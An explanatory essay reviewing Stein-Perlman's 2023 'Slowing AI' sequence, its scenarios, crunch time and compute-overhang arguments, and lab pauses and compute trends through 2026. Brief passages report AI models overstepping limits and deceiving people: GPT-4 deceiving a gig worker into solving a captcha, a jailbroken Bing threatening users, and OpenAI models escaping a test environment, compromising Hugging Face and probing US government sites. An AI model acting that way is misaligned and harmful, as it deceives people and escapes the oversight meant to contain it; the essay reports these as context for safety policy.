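# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Slowing AI" sequence (2023) and how its arguments have held up

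## What was the "Slowing AI" sequence, and how far did it get?

"Slowing AI" is a sequence of nine posts that Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in 2023 for LessWrong, an online forum where the dangers of advanced AI are one of the topics discussed. In it, he asks which ways of slowing AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably final) and which would raise it. In the introduction, he told readers to expect some interventions to be bad and some to be great. He added that "slowing AI" is often a poor name for the real goal, which also includes gaining time at the right moment and slowing the risky kinds of AI specifically.

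Stein-Perlman worked at AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on questions about the future of AI and keeps it on a public wiki. The press mostly cited the group for its 2022 survey of AI researchers, which he co-wrote. According to AI Impacts' newsletter for January to March 2023, he had also written a post on ten frameworks for thinking about AI strategy, summarized a survey of American opinion on AI and, with a colleague, listed what the best AI systems of the time could do. The group supported the project on slowing AI that includes the sequence.

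### Why people were discussing a slowdown

If you fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world, you can try to build a harmless one first, or try to keep anyone from building the dangerous one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022), Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, argued that the second response was basic and obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration. The essay disputes the common belief that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology. It lists cases where people did hold back, or moved far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. These include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

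Grace was not the first on LessWrong to propose something like this, but the essay reached people outside the forum. By the end of March 2023, Vox had interviewed Grace for an article on the case for slowing down AI.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large technological risks, released an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *AI Pause Debate Week*, the introduction to a series of posts from later that year, reports 30,000 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) noted that no pause had followed. The letter did bring a topic discussed on forums to public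 attention, and Stein-Perlman's first posts came out within weeks of it.

### The nine posts

A reading list and "Foundations", the main post of the sequence, both appeared on 17 April 2023. "Foundations" lists 22 considerations that bear on whether a given way of slowing AI is a good idea, and Stein-Perlman meant the list to be close to exhaustive. Some of the considerations count against delay. For instance, slowing AI leaves more time for people to misuse weaker systems, and for wars and other technological disasters to happen before a powerful and safe AI could help prevent them. The post ends with "frames", ways of looking at the problem that he suggested trying but did not assert as true.

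The sequence relies on a few terms. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. *Leading labs* are the companies with the most capable AI systems at a given time; in 2023 Stein-Perlman listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI "and maybe Anthropic". The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or delay of making a model safe. A lab well ahead of its rivals can accept this and stay ahead, but a lab with a competitor close behind may not risk it. This is much of the reason the sequence is concerned with who is ahead. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Two of the nine posts have the word in their titles and consist largely of such questions, many of them answered "I don't know".

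Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Interventions* (2023), published on 18 April, lists things that governments, labs and others might do. Its longest part covers the inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, outside research, talent and AI research tools. The entries range from familiar ones, such as export controls, to odd ones, such as buying up computing power to raise its price for everyone else. A footnote repeats Grace's suggestion of a journal that would verify results and announce that they exist without revealing them, as physicists around Leo Szilárd did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from Germany. Stein-Perlman called the post "underdeveloped" and said that he did not necessarily endorse what was on the list. Developing tests for dangerous capabilities and getting leading labs to agree to them did seem promising to him. He was also tentatively excited about labs coordinating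 to slow down at the last minute, once demonstrations of risk had become frightening enough.

*Slowing AI: Crunch time* (2023), a short post expanding one item of "Foundations", followed sometime before autumn. Crunch time is the period when AI systems are nearly dangerous but nobody has yet deployed dangerous ones. The post covers what extra time is good for, what is different near the end, and whether gaining time now uses up the chance to gain it later. The two "Stopping dangerous AI" posts date from 9 May.

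The remaining three date from September. Stein-Perlman published *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) on 10 September with the note "Written quickly". It covers how much American rules would slow American labs relative to everyone else, and how bad that would be. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) addresses the worry that a cap on training compute would only lead to a sudden jump later. *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) reduces the 22 considerations to four variables and gives a one-word verdict on each of seven scenarios. In it, Stein-Perlman also specifies which AI he wanted to slow. Robotics, image generation and medical imaging seemed safe to him, as did perhaps everything else except large language models, some systems for biology and chemistry, and some reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

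Stein-Perlman put the posts in order of priority and quality and graded them himself.

| Post | Date (2023) | Author's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Reading list" | 17 April | important |
| "Foundations" | 17 April | important |
| *How to think about slowing AI* | September | important |
| *Cruxes for overhang* | September | good |
| *Crunch time* | between April and September | good |
| *Cruxes on US lead* | 10 September | good |
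| *Interventions* | 18 April | bad |
| "Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal lab behavior" | 9 May | bad |
| "Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal US behavior" | 9 May | bad |

The three posts he graded as bad are the three about what people should do. In *How to think about slowing AI*, which he recommended as the best short introduction, he called the questions of which scenarios are realistic and which interventions are feasible "vital" but said he would not consider them there. The introduction to the sequence is labeled "work in progress". By his own account, then, he made good progress on the considerations but not much on choosing between measures.

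### The two unfinished drafts

Both "Stopping dangerous AI" posts open with a notice that they are unfinished drafts, that they do not have the answers, and that readers are better off with the reading lists. Stein-Perlman changed "slowing" to "stopping" because he thought that strategists see speed as something to increase or decrease, whereas a company or government more naturally aims to stop something.

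In the first draft, he asked what he would do if he controlled a leading lab and knew that he would stay in control. His answers include pausing work on dangerous systems and persuading others to pause, publishing less, tightening security, limiting access to deployed models, and committing in advance to slow down near the end. After that, the draft becomes notes to himself. He began but never worked out a model in which everything depends on a single critical deployment, whose outcome depends on the quality of the safety research done by then and on whether the lab incurs the alignment tax. The draft ends with a list of goals, several of which are just a word or two and a question mark.

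The draft on the US government gets somewhat further. Its ideal is a test that reveals whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe, with audits of every large training run and a shutdown of any run that fails. Stein-Perlman saw two obstacles. Good tests did not exist, and the only known way to make an AI system safe was to keep it too weak to do great harm. He then listed policy options without ranking them. The most concrete is a ceiling on training compute that rises on a schedule, for example 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and doubling each year after that. He had heard that mandatory limits on publishing were hopeless, and he wrote that he felt confused about making developers liable for the harm their systems do.

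### What the reading list shows about the field

The reading list opened with the remark that there was "little research focused on whether or how to slow AI progress", so most of its entries covered related topics, such as the governance of computing hardware, publication practices, racing between developers, or past cases of technological restraint. Many were not public. Of the six entries on the levers available to governments and labs, one was a draft, another referred to various private collections of policy ideas, and a third was an earlier post by Stein-Perlman. The regulation heading had no entries, although a month earlier 30,000 people had signed a letter whose demand might well have required a law.

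Stein-Perlman had read about half of the list. In its last part, he states that "there are no experts on slowing AI" and names people who might be worth talking to, including himself. He also suspected a small bias in the literature, since the people who write about slowing AI are probably the ones who are optimistic about it. That seems right, and it applies equally to his own sequence.

### AI Pause Debate Week

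The last of the three "important" posts was part of a debate about whether to push for a pause on AI development. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited the participants to post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The debate opened on 16 September 2023 with three posts, and one more was planned for each day after that. David Manheim described what a pause would involve, Nora Belrose of the open-source AI group EleutherAI set out its risks, and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy proposed a concrete policy. The other participants included Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab.

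Their positions differed widely. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held that the world needed a pause on large training runs, through an agreement between countries and international companies (*Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, 2023). Holly Elmore wanted campaigners to take the case to the general public. Stein-Perlman thought a strong global treaty would be great but an American moratorium at that moment would be bad. In his closing summary, Scott Alexander wrote that everyone involved believed AI was dangerous, but that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023). There was at least some agreement that in a successful pause, governments would ban frontier models, for example those with more training compute than GPT-4.

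One reader complained that contributors to the debate were weighing the effects of a pause but ignoring the effects of campaigning for one, even though campaigning might do good if no pause ever came. Stein-Perlman's sequence has the same gap. It covers the effects of slowing AI in much more detail than the effects of advocating for it.

### Readers and later use

The sequence found a small audience. On LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on the subject, "Reading list" has 47 points and "Foundations" 45, against 558 for Grace's essay. *Cruxes on US lead* has 26 points, *Interventions* 19 and the draft on labs 8, and neither of the last two has any comments. Points measure votes rather than readership, and a reference work tends to get fewer of them than an essay with a thesis. Still, Stein-Perlman's short post of February 2023 on public support for regulation has 114. The debate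 also got more points than the sequence, with 263 for Elmore's contribution and 252 for West's announcement on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page.

The sequence left few traces in later writing. One online case for limits on training compute cites Stein-Perlman's idea of crunch time as an objection to answer. People usually trace the slowdown position to Grace instead. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom and three pathways to slowing* (2025), by the forum user GideonF, dates the idea's popularity from Grace's "seminal piece". The shortage of research that the reading list recorded has persisted, at least in part. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an EA Forum post that was online by June 2026, says that people have now argued at length about whether to slow down but have still given little attention to how.

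Stein-Perlman soon moved on to other work. AI Impacts' newsletter for April to June 2023 mentions his work on slowing AI in one line and reports that he had started a project on how to evaluate AI labs' safety practices. He added no posts to the sequence after September 2023, and in the following years he published assessments of AI companies.

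## When does slowing AI help, and when does it backfire?

"Foundations" starts from the claim that more time before powerful AI would lower the risk of catastrophe, all else being equal. Most of the post is about what else changes when AI is slowed. A cap on training runs and a rise in chip prices might both delay dangerous AI by a month, but they hold back different developers and leave different ones in front. Stein-Perlman thought that such side effects could outweigh the delay, so a measure could slow AI and still make a catastrophe more likely.

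A footnote to *Slowing AI: Crunch time* compares three ways of slowing AI. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would let trailing labs catch up with the leaders. More expensive computing power would slow all labs by roughly the same amount. If ideas spread less freely, trailing labs would lose the most.

Seven of Stein-Perlman's 22 considerations are about time: how much there is, how much of it comes near the end, how fast labs could scale up training compute, and what people could do with the extra months, such as safety research, policy work, recruiting people to the field or covering the alignment tax. Five are about who leads and who has influence, including the number of labs near the frontier and the relation between the West and China. Four are about attitudes, such as whether labs see the risk and still like the safety community after it has tried to slow them down.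 Four are about the technology and how labs handle it, such as whether a measure affects only dangerous kinds of AI. Only two, misuse and disasters unrelated to AI, count directly against delay. Stein-Perlman gave no weights, so readers can use the list to look for a proposal's side effects but not to add them up.

### Four variables and seven verdicts

In *How to think about slowing AI*, he kept four variables. The first is the time until someone deploys a critical system, which he defined as an AI system that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or that could carry out a "pivotal act" (an action big enough to end the danger) if aligned. The second is the length of crunch time, the period just before that deployment. An extra month of crunch time increases both variables, because it also adds a month to the time until deployment.

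The third variable is the safety of the labs that build critical systems. Making labs more careful or slowing the careless ones would improve it. The fourth is how inclined labs are to coordinate instead of racing. Stein-Perlman expected coordination to be easier if there are few leading labs, they trust each other, and they are all in one country or at least in allied countries.

He then applied the variables to seven scenarios.

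| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | great | More time, a longer crunch time and almost no downside |
| One careful leading lab slows now, alone | bad | Little delay, and the lab loses its say over what happens later |
| All leading labs slow together during crunch time | great | The delay comes when time is worth most |
| All leading labs slow together now | bad | They use up a lead that they will need later |
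| Strong global treaty | great | No lab anywhere may act unsafely, though the treaty could collapse |
| Strong US regulation | good | American labs must act safely, but the frontier could move abroad |
| US moratorium now | bad | A short one delays little and weakens the leaders; labs abroad would overtake during a long one |

These verdicts rest on two assumptions in his footnotes. The first is that AI safety is hard enough for small changes in the variables to matter a lot. The second is that other threats can be left out, though he granted that they are a reason to want powerful AI sooner. Uniform slowing therefore has "almost no downside" only if one sets aside the two considerations that count directly against delay.

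A short American moratorium shows how the variables work together. Suppose the US had forbidden training runs larger than GPT-4's for six months in 2023, with no further restrictions afterward.

*Time until critical systems.* The halt would delay dangerous AI by less than six months, because Stein-Perlman expected faster progress for a while afterward.

Suppose labs make up four of the six months after the halt. People then gain six months with 2023 models and lose four with stronger ones. If a later month is worth more than one and a half times an earlier one, the loss outweighs the gain. Crunch time gets shorter only if labs are still catching up when it begins, which is far from certain if the halt ended years earlier.

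The limit constrains the labs that were about to exceed it. Stein-Perlman considered these labs relatively safety-conscious, so the labs that catch up to them are probably less so.

Coordination is harder now that more labs are near the frontier, some of them outside the US, where American law does not apply. More labs would have to sign any later agreement.

The moratorium therefore improves one variable slightly and leaves the others the same or worse. A strong global treaty improves all four. The delay lasts, labs cannot spend crunch time racing, the rules hold careless labs back the most, and nobody outside the agreement can take over the lead. The treaty and the moratorium might forbid the same training runs, but they differ in how many countries they cover and how long they last.

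But the comparison is somewhat unfair. Stein-Perlman compared a treaty that he assumed had a good definition of dangerous AI and strong verification with a moratorium that had the flaws expected of a real one. He also exempted moratoria that lead to a strong policy regime from his verdict, so much of it depends on a guess about politics. David Manheim objected in the comments that the scenarios describe end states and ignore who does what to reach them, even though the process determines the result in politics. Another commenter thought an American moratorium could be the precedent for a treaty. Stein-Perlman agreed that domestic policy can lead to international law, and he called thinking about end states a necessary but insufficient first step.

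### The argument for waiting until crunch time

"Slowing AI" rates a simultaneous slowdown by all leading labs as "great" during crunch time but "bad" in 2023. The argument for this holds only if time is worth more when dangerous systems are near, people can tell when that period has come, and labs will then be able and willing to slow down.

Stein-Perlman gave several reasons for the first premise: safety researchers will have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous models will look like, governments and labs will be more worried, and a lab can cover the alignment tax for a particular model only once that model exists. He also listed changes that would make the period harder to use, such as more people competing for influence and a world that "looks much crazier and changes much faster". He concluded that crunch time is roughly more valuable, but that the size of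 the difference is unclear even for a particular goal. One forum commenter guessed that a year with advanced models might be worth ten times as much to safety research as a year with the models of the time, but also gave a counterargument, that discarding bad theories and finding better ones takes years of sequential work, however capable the models are.

Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, was skeptical of the whole argument and wanted limits on training compute almost as soon as possible. On the value of extra time late in AI development, he granted that if someone had spent billions to train GPT-3 years early, alignment research in the meantime would have been much more useful. But he thought GPT-3 might have been a special case, because it confirmed for researchers which kind of AI to study. He also expected AI to speed up the easy parts of research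 but not progress on the core of the alignment problem.

Most of Gloor's objections concern the second premise. Stein-Perlman had characterized crunch time by strategic clarity, open windows of opportunity and almost-scary models. Gloor thought each arguably applied already. Policymakers had become receptive after ChatGPT, and he worried that this window might be closing. A jailbroken Bing chatbot had threatened users, and GPT-4 had deceived a gig worker into solving a captcha for it. He argued that strategic clarity comes in degrees and that many uncertainties may last until it is too late to act on them. He asked, "If not now, when?" and wanted to know which specific signs people were waiting for.

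Gloor added that slowing too late is the worse error because it is irrecoverable. Slowing too early might be fine, because if transformative AI is more than a decade away, whoever evades the limits cannot yet do existential damage. Even a crunch time that everyone recognizes would not last indefinitely, since algorithms keep improving under any cap on compute, so slowing has to start somewhat earlier to gain time near the end.

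A commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* made a similar request four months later, asking for criteria that the world had not yet met but very likely would before dangerous systems arrived. Stein-Perlman had written in a footnote that crunch time had not begun, and that he expected to predict it decently well about a year ahead by noticing near-dangerous capabilities, which he did not name. When another commenter asked which predictors he was using, he replied with a definition, saying that crunch time mostly means a time shortly before critical systems when alignment research is much more productive. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe how soon a system that does not exist yet will arrive.

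Although the post does not mention Gloor, he does answer Gloor's asymmetry by arguing that slowing too early has a downside if the careful labs use up their lead. Gloor had anticipated this and thought people overstated how easily new developers would catch up. Who is right depends on the size of the lead. I think Gloor had the better argument about the demand for signs.

The third premise got the least attention. Stein-Perlman's ideal was that leading labs slow down until the risk of waiting is as great as the risk of going ahead, and then deploy. A company would have to hold back its most valuable product for as long as its own judgment of the risk required. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* warns that the longer a lab stays near a dangerous capability, the more time thieves have to steal the model. The post also acknowledges that people may not know they are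 in such a period while they are in it.

### Has crunch time begun?

Since 2023, AI companies have written down signs of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. METR notes that each company's policy is different. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. This is close to what the commenter asked for, but each company sets its own thresholds.

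In the summer of 2026, a model may have met one of these thresholds, the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It describes a model that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have that ability. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was out and in such demand that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. Stein-Perlman had hoped for about a year of warning, but Astra was released less than five weeks after OpenAI's determination. Astra is not a critical system in his sense, since a model can be very good at hacking without being able to end the world. Still, the case suggests that a threshold written years ahead does not guarantee early notice.

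Another possible sign is how much AI research AI does itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also covers research in general, so it does not show that alignment research has become much more productive, as Stein-Perlman's definition requires. Still, such a steep rise in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that the period is far off. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress.

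Forecasts have moved in the same direction. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Stein-Perlman had once given a 50% chance of human-level AI within nine years. If the new forecasts are roughly right, the year of warning he counted on has started.

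There is no agreed sign, however. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 23 November 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for limits. By several of the labs' own indicators, such a yardstick should already have been in use by then.

### Have the labs slowed down?

OpenAI has briefly slowed its own AI development more than once. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence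 about the models' behavior. Many other Astra workloads also had to wait for stricter security. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision a few days later, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output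 within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

An eleven-day pause at one lab can show that a company is able and willing to stop for a safety reason, even with a stock market listing ahead, but it shows little else. Eleven days are too short for a lab to lose its place or for researchers to learn much from the models they have. OpenAI used the time to repair its containment, then carried on. The pause also did not test coordination, because it did not depend on any other lab joining. Stein-Perlman's seven scenarios do not include a leading lab that slows down alone and late, but he did count on this happening. One of his reasons against slowing alone in 2023 was that a careful lab should stay in front so that it could slow down later.

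In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained in the new version that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Stein-Perlman made nearly the same argument against a lab slowing alone, but he applied it to the years before crunch time. Anthropic gave a second reason in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company held that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some releases and that "neither is stopping".

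If careful labs will not slow down alone, the lead they kept is useful mainly for slowing down together, which they are more willing than able to do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet, The Decoder reported. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs. Later that month, President Trump said that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

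## Would a cap on training compute lead to a sudden jump later?

Suppose governments banned training runs above a certain size. Chip makers would go on improving their chips, and companies might go on building data centers. When the ban ended, labs could use everything that had built up in the meantime, and AI might advance within months by as much as it would otherwise have advanced in years. According to this argument, known as the overhang objection, a pause would replace steady progress, which people can watch and respond to, with a standstill and then a leap.

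Stein-Perlman called the objection "far too strong" in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. It does not apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas. Even a cap on training compute, he wrote, leads to a jump only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the cap and progress can then return roughly to where it would have been without one.

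### What people mean by "overhang"

In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Stein-Perlman advised people to define the term or avoid it. When he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. He thought this concept wasn't useful because the amount of hardware needed depends on how good the methods are. He thought the best definition was how far labs could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word in roughly this sense and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

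Others use "overhang" differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can make far better use of existing computers. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* had in mind the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the amount needed to run it. GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 GPUs for training, but about eight can run it. Replying on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman agreed that this gap is worth noticing, because a single training run can let anyone with the model's weights use, on a large scale, a capability that nobody had before. But he did not think small changes in the gap should affect many decisions.

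### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

Stein-Perlman compared two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In the catch-up model, labs return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they are allowed to. In the old-rate model, progress resumes at its former speed, so a one-year pause leaves labs permanently a year behind.

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute would normally grow tenfold a year, but a cap holds growth to twofold a year for two years. When the cap ends, the largest run uses 4 times as much compute as at the start instead of 100 times, a 25-fold gap.

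| Model | Compute after year three (start = 1) | Growth in year three | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 1,000 | 250-fold | none |
| Halfway, on a logarithmic scale | 200 | 50-fold | about 0.7 years |
| Old rate | 40 | 10-fold | about 1.4 years |

He expected the truth to lie "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where". Full catch-up seemed unrealistic to him because labs learn by doing. A lab would handle a training run of 10^28 FLOP better if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and by helping with the research. A lab under a cap gets less of all this. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by making people reluctant to continue, but he thought that on balance the feedback speeds it up.

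The choice of model also determines whether a leading lab that pauses keeps its lead. A lab that can catch up afterward keeps its lead but produces a jump, while one that can only resume at the old rate avoids the jump but permanently loses some of its lead. So a critic cannot count both the full jump and the full loss of lead against a pause. Stein-Perlman comes close to doing this when he rejects a short American moratorium because progress would be faster afterward and the leaders would be weaker. Both can happen if labs partly catch up, but then each effect is smaller. His verdict is easier to reconcile with "far too strong", since a short ban with a fixed end meets his first condition by design.

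### Would a cap end suddenly?

Stein-Perlman thought a sudden jump after a cap was "plausible but far from inevitable". The cap might expire, a court might strike it down, or the government might change its mind, for instance after a "Sputnik moment" in which a rival country demonstrated something impressive. Labs might also evade the cap. Governments can watch for runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than for runs above 10^20, but any fixed threshold gets harder to police as computing power becomes more plentiful. He advised anyone designing a cap to think about what comes after it, and he preferred a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, to a cap that just ends.

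Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that ending a pause gradually would not fully solve the problem. While the government relaxed the limit, the hardware that labs could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage a careful schedule, because when to lift the pause would become a culture war issue. The first point holds for any schedule that returns labs to their old path. A government could instead raise the ceiling at the ordinary rate and leave the delay in place, but it would have to defend the ceiling for as long as it wanted the delay.

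### How bad would a jump be?

Belrose argued that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve so abruptly that people have no time to notice and correct mistakes. In Belrose's view, a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely and would make safety research worse while it lasted. Before GPT-3 in 2020, Belrose argued, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories achieved very little. If researchers had nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, the field would enter another "winter".

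According to the essay, the performance that a dollar of GPUs buys doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and labs would get the whole gain at once if the pause ended abruptly. Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by a research institute that tracks computing power, puts it at 49% a year since 2023, or more than 50-fold over a decade. Better chips would matter little after a short pause, though. According to the dashboard, the cost of training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and their compute grows fivefold, so most of the growth in compute comes from spending more. After a one-year pause, labs would have chips about 1.5 times as good for the money, and the rest of any jump would have to come from higher spending.

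Stein-Perlman partly agreed with Belrose, but he thought a rapid increase in training compute was less likely, and would be smaller and less harmful, than Belrose did. He doubted that the price of computing power was what limited the largest runs, because nobody had yet done a run costing $1 billion. He guessed that returns diminish sharply when a lab goes more than a couple of orders of magnitude beyond existing models, or that huge clusters are hard to use efficiently. He would also accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, because he was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment and more optimistic that safety research on current models would carry over to powerful ones.

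He also objected to the assumption that every pause must end before anyone builds human-level AI. If a cap stops labs slightly below that level, better algorithms and more computing power when running the model might let them reach it without a larger training run. Dangerous AI would then arrive without a sudden jump, while the cap was still in force.

The kind of progress a pause stops may matter as much as how long the pause lasts. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post written for the 2023 debate, describes a model that adds up progress from investment, hardware and software. A takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed level. Labs can still make any remaining gains during the takeoff, and software gains come fastest because they require no new factories. Pausing software research beforehand therefore makes the takeoff faster. Raising investment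 does too. In one run, tripling the rate at which labs used up the room for investment more than doubled the takeoff's maximum speed. By the same logic, a cap that held down spending on training but left software research alone could make a takeoff slower. The author chose many of the parameters arbitrarily, so only the direction of these effects is of interest.

### How fast have training runs grown?

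No government has yet imposed a cap and then lifted it. The evidence since 2023 comes from labs that were free to scale up, and it bears only on Stein-Perlman's second condition. It can show how quickly labs could raise training compute, but not how much they would have stored up under a ban.

GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $40 million. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $490 million. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, still shows the most expensive known run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

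Companies no longer publish these figures, so estimates for the newest models are rougher. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. At Grok 4's cost per operation, such a run would cost about $1.3 billion, and somewhat less on newer chips. So someone probably did the billion-dollar run Stein-Perlman asked about, or one close to it, about three years later.

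He also asked whether a lab could quickly do a training run of 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the size of GPT-4's. No lab could do so in 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-size runs the largest data center could do each month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that number, to over 40, by the end of 2026. At that rate, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take up to a year. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to just over two months.

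This allows a rough measurement of overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. In nine months, Colossus 2 could do at least 7 × 10^27 FLOP, five or six times the estimate for the largest models of 2026. So even without a cap, there is already an overhang of about a year of normal growth. To use it, the owner would have to stop all other work at the site, and the lab would need enough data and methods that work at that scale. According to the LessWrong post, a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

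OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a big step up in compute, but many people found it disappointing when it came out in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This supports Stein-Perlman's guess that a lab cannot advance just by buying more compute.

The closest precedent for lifting a cap is the end of a lull in scaling that the labs chose themselves. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Data centers kept growing, and the article warned that scaling "could come back with a vengeance". If the estimate for 2026 is right, training compute has since risen to about 65 times GPT-4's. *My picture of the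 present in AI* guesses that Mythos was about eight months of normal progress ahead of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. That is a large step, but modest for a more than twentyfold increase in compute, although models in between may have accounted for part of the increase. Compute seems able to catch up much faster than capabilities. But this was not a ban, and the labs had spent the lull finding other ways to improve their models.

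### Would the chips be there?

Whether labs could catch up within a year also depends on what they build during the cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a lab has to wait for computing power:

- about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth of GPUs;
- one to two years to build a $3 billion data center;
- two to three years for a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion;
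- four to five years if it takes a new chip factory, at around $300 billion.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait, so the 250-fold growth in the example above would add more than two years. Labs could not catch up in one year unless the chips were already in place. Some sites are built faster, such as xAI's first Colossus site, which took 122 days, but Epoch AI now says a gigawatt-scale data center typically takes about two years.

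Long lead times prevent a jump only if the cap also slows data center construction. A limit on single training runs might not slow it, because labs would still need data centers to serve customers and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Labs could also rent more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

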